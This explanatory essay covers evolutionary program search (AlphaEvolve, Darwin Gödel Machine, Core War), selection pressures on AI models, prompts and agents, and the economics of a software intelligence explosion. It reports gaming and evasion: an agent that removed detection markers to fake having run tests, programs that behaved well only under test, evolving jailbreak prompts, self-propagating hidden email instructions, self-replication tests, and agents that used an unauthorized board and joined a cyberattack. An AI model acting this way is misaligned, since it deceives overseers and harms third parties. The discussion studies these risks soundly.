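Random changes break most programs. A language model trained on human-written code can propose changes that are likely to run and may even be sensible. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses such models, as a population of programs that improves through a loop that "mimics natural selection".

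A person gives AlphaEvolve instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, the system then takes programs from its database and has language models modify them. Only correct programs with high scores are added to the database as possible parents for later programs.

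Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that researchers tested the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One program it evolved, which assigns jobs to computers, recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve relies on, and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Evolved software has therefore begun to make small improvements to the system that evolves it.

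Its most famous result concerns the multiplication of 4-by-4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The obvious method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven instead of eight, and using it twice gives 7 × 7, or 49, for the 4-by-4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that applying it repeatedly to larger matrices gives a method faster than Strassen's. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix requires six levels of repetition, so the saving is:

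1 − (48 ÷ 49)⁶ = 11.6%

That count includes only multiplications. In September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* gave a version that also works for ordinary real numbers and needs 204 other operations at each level of recursion. The paper does not claim that the method runs faster on a real computer.

In a result from August 2026, the researchers' contribution can be separated from AlphaEvolve's, which is rare. The number of steps needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n to the power ω, and nobody knows the smallest possible ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of the improvement came from the researchers, who reformulated the problem and designed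 a new way to search for solutions. The other 40% came from AlphaEvolve's refinements to their search program. For matrices with a million rows, the full improvement reduces n to the power ω by only about 0.2%, so its interest is theoretical.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published in May, reports that the system now regularly helps design the company's AI chips. It also found better rules for managing stored data in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. On a problem in running electricity grids, the company says AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The method is no longer exclusive to Google, since *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

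The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to coding agents, which are programs that let a language model edit files and run commands. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Zhang's team replaced the proof with a test. The system picks an agent from its archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores poorly, because it may have better descendants.

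Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Versions of the experiment without the archive, or without self-modification, did worse. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, while evolution improved the tools and procedures around it, such as how the agent viewed files and chose among several attempted repairs.

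### One evolutionary loop in Core War

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve programs that fight each other. Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which two or more programs, called warriors, share a memory of typically 8,000 cells. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, for example by writing an instruction into memory that stops any program that runs it. The researchers' loop works as follows:

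1. Choose a starting warrior as the opponent.
2. Take a warrior from the archive and ask a language model to improve it, with a short manual for the game's language.
3. Put the new warrior into memory with its opponent and let them fight.
4. Score the new warrior by how long it survives and how quickly it eliminates the others.
5. Classify it by how much memory it uses and how many processes it starts, and keep it if it beats the best warrior so far in that class.
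6. After many repetitions, add the best warrior to the list of opponents and start a new round from step 2.

For the score, the living warriors share a fixed amount of credit at each moment. In a fight between two warriors over 80,000 steps, each gets one point if both survive to the end. If A eliminates B after 20,000 steps, they split the credit for the first quarter and A takes all the rest:

A: 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75 points

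B: 0.25 points

The classes in step 5 stop one successful type from filling the archive. When the researchers put every warrior in the same class, the results got worse.

Warriors that the language model wrote without evolution each defeated an average of 1.7% of 294 human-designed warriors. Eight of them together defeated 22.1%, counting a human warrior as defeated if any of the eight beat it. The researchers then ran one round of evolution, with 1,000 repetitions, against each human warrior, and the resulting collection defeated 89.1%. This comparison favors evolution, which had hundreds of thousands of attempts instead of eight. The average evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9% of the human designs, so most were specialists in beating one opponent.

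Each new warrior faced a growing list of earlier champions, and further rounds produced warriors that did well against a wider range of opponents. One defeated or tied with 84.5% of the human-written warriors. Separate runs that started from 96 different opponents also converged on similar behaviour, although their code remained different. Biologists call this convergent evolution. Insects and mammals, for example, evolved eyes independently.

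Change slowed as the rounds went on, partly because each new champion made up a smaller share of the opponents, from half when there were two to a tenth when there were ten. Keeping fewer past champions as opponents would make the challenge change more between rounds, but warriors would then be more likely to go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Keeping ten champions instead of one reduced such cycles by 77%.

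### How much of the improvement comes from evolution?

A rising score doesn't show what produced it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs, each with 100 repetitions, of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contests. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were exact copies of lines already deleted from the same lineage. This share grew over time in 118 of the runs.

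The best program in a run was typically only six changes away from the starting program in mathematics, and four in the contests. Most attempts were dead ends. The lineage Lenski traced in Avida had 111 tiny steps. Language models make much larger changes, which saves time but leaves selection with fewer changes to accumulate.

Many of the later gains in mathematics came from adjusting constants in the code rather than inventing methods. A standard tuning procedure, with 24 trials per program, searched for better constants in 15 programs taken from the middle of runs. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the entire run. On one geometry problem, evolution had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning reached 0.886.

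They also found that a higher score did not always mean a better program. In the contests, the systems could see their scores on public tests but not on the private tests that decide the real ranking. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their programs improved on the public tests but not in general. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

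These runs were small and did not include any of Google's, so AlphaEvolve may waste less effort. But the findings are a good reason to compare any evolutionary system with simpler methods given the same amount of computing.

### Breeding and natural selection

Dog breeders don't make mutations or puppies, but they choose which dogs reproduce. In AlphaEvolve, people and language models control even more of the process:

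| System | Where changes come from | What makes the copies | What decides survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Random errors | The programs | Speed of copying, and avoiding deletion |
| BFF soup | Random errors and other programs | The programs | Not being overwritten |
| Avida | Random errors | The programs | Speed of copying, with rewards that researchers chose |
| Digital Red Queen | A language model | The surrounding system | Fights under rules that researchers chose |
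| AlphaEvolve | Language models | The surrounding system | A score that the user chose |

Godfrey-Smith's point that selection by humans is still selection applies to the whole table, but whether a human sets the goal affects what the programs become. A breeder can change the goal, though this can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months adjusting their problem statements and scores before these guided the system towards valid solutions. Parasites evolved among Tierra's programs, which had no such guidance.

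AlphaEvolve resembles natural selection less than dog breeding does, because its mutations are directed. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, but a language model can read a program and suggest a fix. AlphaEvolve is closer to an engineering team that tries many designs and keeps the best. Digital Red Queen is somewhat closer to natural selection, because the opponents change as the warriors improve, but researchers still define what counts as winning.

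Selective breeding doesn't guarantee that programs will behave as intended. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test from its inputs and not copy themselves during it, while still copying quickly everywhere else. Something similar happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang's team wanted agents to stop claiming that they had run tests when they hadn't, and used special markers in the agents' records to detect such claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

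In both cases selection favoured what the test measured over what the researchers wanted. This is the best experimental support for the fear that evolving programs could escape human control. Yet Ofria noticed the problem and randomised the test's inputs, and Zhang's team could read the agent's code and discard it. Neither program could keep itself running against its makers' wishes. Core War's warriors are even more confined, because they are written in a language that only a simulated machine can run.

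The experiments are also weak evidence that selection among programs will produce general intelligence. Selection built EQU from simpler functions over 111 steps, but Lenski's team had chosen rewards that led to it. AlphaEvolve works on a much wider range of problems, but mostly because it uses language models that learned from human writing, and it still needs problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody has an automatic score for general intelligence as hard to cheat as a count of multiplications. Without one, a digital-domain Singularity would need either a world rich enough for useful abilities to evolve unguided, which no experiment has yet produced, or people who keep inventing better tests.

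## Whether AI systems in use are under selection

Companies replace their AI models every few months, users copy prompts from one another, and testers check whether AI agents can copy themselves. Models, prompts and agents could each be replicators, and if they are, selection may already be changing AI in ways its makers didn't plan. But meeting Lewontin's three conditions for selection wouldn't show how dangerous this is, because dog breeding meets them too.

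### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gives the best-known argument that selection will turn AI against people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that competition between companies and between militaries will weaken safety measures, and that natural selection will then determine which AI agents survive. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish. He doesn't think a few careful developers could prevent this, because agents from less careful ones would outcompete theirs.

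Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, but whether the extra ones are profitable depends on enforcement. If breaking a rule earns a company $10,000 but costs it $200,000 when somebody notices, doing so is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below 5%. Above that, competition favours the law-abiding agent. Hendrycks expects detection to get worse, because companies that see no mistakes for months will stop checking, and because the most successful agents will be good at deceiving people.

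*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls any trait selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI has feelings or desires. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. By this standard, a product could be selfish without any tendency to attack anyone, and satisfied customers would spread it.

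### Models

AI models vary. Inheritance is harder to trace, because a new model can take training data, code or weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from an older one, or learn from the older model's outputs. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models didn't share an origin.

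Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide better evidence of family resemblance. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg (2025) studied the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and linked each adapted model to the one it came from. Models in the same family were more similar to each other than to other models, as inheritance requires, and some families were far larger than others.

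But two models adapted from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would have left each closer to the parent than to the other. If each model changed five features out of a hundred at random, it would differ from the parent in five and from the other model in about ten. Developers must therefore have been changing their models in similar directions.

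The leading AI systems are replaced quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to the early summer of 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

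This turnover is good evidence of competition but weak evidence of selection, because a model's rank on an index doesn't measure how many copies of it exist. Some differences in score are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 161.0, with a margin of error of several points on each. A company can also overtake its own model, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, which had scored 157.9.

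The most widely used model may not be the best one either. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* records that GPT-4o powered ChatGPT from mid-2024 to 2025 and scored 128. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, available since February 2025, scored about 142.

GPT-4o's retirement shows how a trait can affect a model's survival. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained that they missed GPT-4o's warm manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It stayed available for about six more months, until OpenAI removed it again in February 2026.

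Models therefore meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, but people make the copies and choose the successors. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They consider the evolution of AI only marginally Darwinian, partly because companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. Borrowing alone is a weak reason, as it was for culture. A stronger reason is that engineers design these systems and can replace whole parts at once.

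Generations of current AI systems are also much longer than those Hendrycks imagines for the future. He describes AIs that alter their own code hundreds of times an hour, so millions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. If every change of lead on Epoch's index counted as a generation, an 80-year lifetime would contain fewer than 600.

Developers have less control over open-weight models, because they can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a company withdraws a dangerous closed model, people may soon be able to download a similar one.

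### Prompts and personas

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives to a model. Prompts are short, easy to copy exactly and easy to edit, so they resemble chain letters much more than models do. Developers already breed prompts. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, systems that produce variants of a prompt and keep those that work best by the developers' criteria and tests.

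Users spread other prompts without any central plan. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 "jailbreak" prompts from websites and chat groups between December 2022 and December 2023. People use these prompts to make a chatbot ignore its rules. The researchers sorted them by similarity into 131 families. They also found 28 accounts whose owners had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, and one highly effective prompt that had stayed online for over 240 days.

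Jailbreak prompts are the clearest case of selection outside the laboratory. They vary, edited versions resemble the originals, and people have an obvious reason to share a prompt that works and drop one that a company has blocked. Shen's team didn't count every copy, so the link between effectiveness and spread is a plausible inference. Selection here favours prompts that defeat the safety rules of the companies whose models they run on, which no developer wanted. But users still do the copying, and most of them want what the prompt does.

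Evidence about personas is mostly anecdotal. In September 2025, Adele Lopez wrote on the website LessWrong that some GPT-4o users had met chatbot characters that talked about spirals and awakening. Some of these characters encouraged users to post text online that was supposed to bring out the same character in other people's chats.

If those passages made the persona appear in new chats, the persona was a replicator. But the same model might produce similar characters without any copying when it talks to many lonely or spiritually curious people. Researchers could test this by giving the passages to one set of new chats and ordinary text of the same length to another, then comparing how often the character appeared. Inheritance remains unproven until somebody does this on a large scale.

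Text can also pass directly between AI agents. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed in a laboratory test that hidden instructions in an email could lead an AI assistant to copy them into its own messages, passing them to the next assistant. That is inheritance, but the test didn't involve competing variants.

Screenshots from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, can't show whether an idea spread among the agents or a few owners asked for it. The site had seemed to offer a chance to observe the whole process, and people shared screenshots of agents apparently founding a religion. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that a human could post while posing as an agent.

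### Agents that copy themselves

An agent that reproduced without its owner's help would fit the digital-domain thesis better than any model or prompt. It would need computers to run its copies, usually in somebody else's data centre, and a way to keep using them. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute judged that AI systems were unlikely to succeed at this in the real world.

Later assessments have not settled the matter. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits that might help an AI escape human control, covering systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies they found on it pointed in opposite directions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that newer systems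 replicated autonomously in controlled tests, but adds that current systems may not yet have lasting motives to copy themselves.

Evaluators have also begun to test how agents respond to pressure. In a scenario from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an automated process keeps shutting down services to save resources, and the evaluators watch whether the agent copies itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls agents that could pay for their own operation a "near-term possibility".

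A population of self-copying agents can last only if each agent leaves an average of at least one working copy before somebody shuts it down. At an average of 0.8, a thousand agents would dwindle to about 107 after ten generations and to one after 31. At 1.2, they would grow to about 6,200 after ten. A test of one agent in a closed environment can't measure this average, because the average depends on how quickly defenders find and remove the copies.

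Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when an AI deployment has become capable of evolving. The average number of surviving copies would be a natural measure, but regulators would want to estimate it before any agents were loose.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents acted outside the company's control. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so the episode is strong evidence that behaviour can spread through messages between agents. It is much weaker evidence of reproduction, because joining an attack doesn't create a new agent and because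 OpenAI moved to contain the group after tracing the attack to it.

Even a lasting population of agents might not evolve, because computers copy files so accurately that an agent's copies would normally be identical. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks leaves the source of mutations unclear. They note that most computer viruses spread at different rates but have no source of variation. A large group of identical agents could likewise do great damage without evolving. To evolve, agents would have to change their own instructions or retrain their models, and pass the changes on.

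If they did, attempts to remove them could leave a population that is harder to remove, as can happen when doctors treat bacteria with antibiotics. Suppose a million agents are loose and a new detection tool removes all but ten, which can evade it. If the survivors double in number every day, there will be more than a million again after 17 days, and the tool will work on none of them.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry thinks that self-copying AIs will probably get loose one day, by accident or because somebody releases them. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, because defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and they would have well-behaved AIs to help them. The comparison with viruses is less encouraging about attackers than about defenders, because people write nearly all the new tricks that viruses use, whereas an agent that can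 program could invent its own.

### Breeders and wild populations

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI is under selection. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection, where no one chooses the traits. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Similarly, AI companies retrain models that behave badly, and customers prefer helpful ones. People control AI's reproduction, so it is domesticated by the usual test in biology.

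Boudry and Friederich admit that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want.

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguished "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think ecosystem scenarios are much closer than Boudry thinks they are. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, which means many people with different aims now do the selecting. A company may select for obedience, but a platform that uses its model may then select for whatever keeps people online.

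Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Medieval farmers bred wheat without a central plan, he argues, and a variety of aims makes it less likely that all AIs will develop in one dangerous direction. He compares a manipulative AI product to a cigarette, which is harmful because of what its manufacturer wants. This answers the charge that selection among AIs is blind, but it is less reassuring about the harm, since a company that selects for engagement can end up with a manipulative product whether or not it wanted one.

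Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people choosing between complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails dangerously once in every 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have less than a 10% chance of revealing the fault. A million uses after release would produce about 100 failures.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that testing has this limit but says that dog breeders faced it too and still produced reliable animals, though they knew nothing about genes. He also argues that greater ability doesn't bring a desire for control, since chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to manage. Chess programs are a limited comparison, however, because they can only choose moves.

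Dogs also can't tell when a breeder is assessing them, whereas Charles Ofria's programs evolved to detect his test and behave differently during it. Boudry and Friederich say that explaining the evolution of selfishness by deception is circular, because an AI would deceive its breeders only if it were already selfish. Ofria's programs are a counterexample, because they had no motives, yet those that behaved well only during the test left more copies.

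Boudry would reply to such cases that nothing similar is at stake for a language model. He quotes the technology researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems trying to survive. Deceiving a user doesn't directly give a released model more descendants. But training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that fools the scorer, so it can favour deception without any competition between whole systems, though it would not by itself produce a drive to survive.

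The two sides disagree less about what to do. Müller and his co-authors want people to keep complete, centralised control over how AI reproduces, according to their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-copying agents.

### Competition between the breeders

The companies that act as breeders of AI can themselves be under selection. If those that give AI more freedom make more money, they will grow while cautious rivals shrink, even though people make every decision. This is the best reply Hendrycks's supporters have to the domestication argument, because it doesn't require AIs to escape or have goals of their own.

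*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about society as a whole. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, they need people less, and people may lose their influence even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile machine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI replaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities.

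How quickly competition alone would do this depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose fully automated companies begin with 10% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while companies that require human approval for important decisions grow by 10%. The automated companies would have a majority after 26 years. This could happen much sooner if the cautious companies copied their rivals instead of slowly losing to them. A law that required human approval everywhere would remove the advantage, unless companies could avoid it by moving abroad.

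Boudry and Friederich doubt that fierce competition must reward dangerous products, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become very safe, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators ground unsafe aircraft. The comparison works well for AI failures that people notice and can trace to a product, but less well for a gradual loss of human influence, which has no equivalent of a crash. Customers might be satisfied with every purchase while people as a group became less important to the economy.

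*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving while important jobs still required people, those workers would keep their bargaining power, and a company that tried to replace them would fall behind its competitors.

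## Whether software can advance without more hardware

In software-only acceleration, AI improves AI ever faster through better programs while the stock of chips stays fixed. The digital-domain thesis doesn't depend on this, because programs could also compete on a growing supply of chips. But if it happened, one of the main claims behind the physical-machine thesis, that hardware sets the pace of progress, would be false. Economists can study the question with methods they already apply to other kinds of research, so this part of the dispute is the closest to being measured.

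### The returns to research

Researchers measure the efficiency of AI software by how much computing power, or "compute", a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. If a new method needs half as much compute, software efficiency has doubled. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r = 2, doubling the total research done so far would make software four times as efficient.

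Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is software efficiency and E is the research effort at a given moment, A grows at the rate:

θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves, λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and θ is a constant. The returns parameter is λ ÷ β.

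Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to:

A^(λ − β)

Each improvement makes the next one come faster if r is above 1, meaning λ is greater than β, and more slowly if r is below 1.

Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. At r = 2, the second doubling takes 8.5 months and the third takes six. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, here about three years and five months, unless software reached a limit first. At r = 1, every doubling takes a year. At r = 0.5, the second takes two years and the third takes four. AI does all the research in each case, but progress accelerates only when r = 2, so Good was wrong to think that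 an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run. The estimate of r from these data is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value slightly above 1 is quite possible. In four other areas of software, including computer vision, the central estimates are above 1, but each rests on a single average growth rate. For the US economy as a whole, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32. Some of the software estimates are based on the computing power needed to train a program, whereas the feedback loop depends partly on the computing power needed to run one.

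Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted the estimates for shortages of compute and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they put the probability that progress would accelerate at about 60%. Each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before at the bottom of that range, and 89% as long at the median.

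A low r doesn't rule out a burst of progress. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to speed up software research by a factor of 2 to 32 before any feedback begins. They give about a 60% chance that AI would then make more than three years' progress in under a year through software alone, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten.

### How fast AI software has improved

Estimates of r for language models depend on how fast their software has been improving, which nobody knows precisely. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His 2024 study found that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of 3 each year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. Scher's 2025 estimate was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho now favours a factor of about 10 a year for the whole training process, with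 an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he suggests his answer could vary from day to day.

The ranges are so wide partly because companies seldom publish how much compute they use. Some methods compare the release dates and training compute of models with similar ability, and a single odd pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, software would become about 244 million (5¹²) times as efficient.

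A narrower measure gives a lower figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year.

Even an accurate figure for past progress might not show how far software could advance without more hardware. At tenfold a year, software would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet Ho points out that the two have fairly similar designs. He thinks better training data explain part of the difference. For instance, DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Some of what looks like progress in software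 therefore depends on hardware that the estimates leave out.

Hardware may also have made the new methods more valuable. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one with 30 times as much compute. If the trend continued up to the largest run they considered, the gain would exceed 20,000-fold, but that run was about 100,000 times as big as any in their experiments, so that figure is uncertain too. If the trend does hold, much of the measured progress could come from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs, and that part would stop if the runs stopped growing.

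### Many researchers and a fixed stock of chips

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. The compute-bottleneck objection is that a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use this formula, here with equal weight on compute (K) and research labour (L):

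output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K × L). Suppose that compute, labour and output all start at 1, and that labour then rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. The results are:

- σ = 0.5: 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0005) = 2.0
- σ = 1: √1,000 = 32
- σ = 2: (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)² = 266

Output here means the speed of software progress before ideas become harder to find. When σ is below 1, the formula also sets a ceiling that no amount of labour can exceed:

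| Elasticity (σ) | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

An essay from Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists typically estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, but automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates are also higher over long periods, because companies find new ways to use whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs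 might reorganise their research in days.

Forethought adds that the studies account for extra workers but not smarter ones. Eight AI researchers, asked for a separate forecast, gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. AIs could also design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Forethought therefore considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and concludes that compute would make little difference in the early stages. But in the table, a 1,000-fold rise in labour gives three times as much speed at σ = 1 as at 0.83, which suggests that the difference would appear fairly soon.

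The ceiling also depends on the equal weights given to compute and labour. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. In this formula, compute's weight should match its share of spending. A weight of two-thirds lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.83 from 32 to 7.6. With the same weight and σ = 1, a 1,000-fold rise in labour makes progress only ten times as fast. Forethought could still defend a ceiling above 30 only if σ were about 0.9 or higher.

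Ho and Whitfill use the same share to estimate r. They take software as improving threefold a year, OpenAI's compute as growing 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. In natural logarithms:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This treats compute as part of the research effort. If compute stops growing and σ is 1, only the labour share still contributes, so r falls to a third of its earlier value, or 0.32. Ho's newer guess of tenfold annual progress would raise r to about 0.67. r would reach 1 only if software improved about thirtyfold a year, which is within Ho's interval but well above his best guess.

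### Evidence on which elasticity is right

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to directly estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for AI companies. In their main model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so software progress could accelerate without more hardware. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ is about zero, and a 1,000-fold rise in labour would achieve nothing. They had little data on research compute and wages, so their result mostly shows how much the estimate depends on whether progress requires experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

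Several observations suggest that large experiments matter. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that most improve large models also take the most compute to find and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

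Forethought has a good reply to the objection that software progress is limited by the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Over the past decade, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If this were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it apparently didn't.

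But the measured progress may have depended on training runs getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI's ability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but improving A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless training compute also increases. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, which is that companies expected to have more chips every year and so had little reason to look for methods that work well without them.

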